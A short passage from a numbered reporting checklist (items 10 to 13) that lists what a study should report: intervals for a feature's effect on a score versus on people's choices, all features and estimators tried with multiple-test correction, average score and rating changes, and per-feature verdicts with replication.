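10. Intervals for the effect on the score, the effect on people's choices, and the gap between them.
11. Every feature, instruction and estimator they tried, and the correction for multiple tests.
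12. The change in average score and average rating for each instruction or system version.
13. The verdict for each feature, including the undecided ones, and the result of repeating the test with new prompts and new raters.
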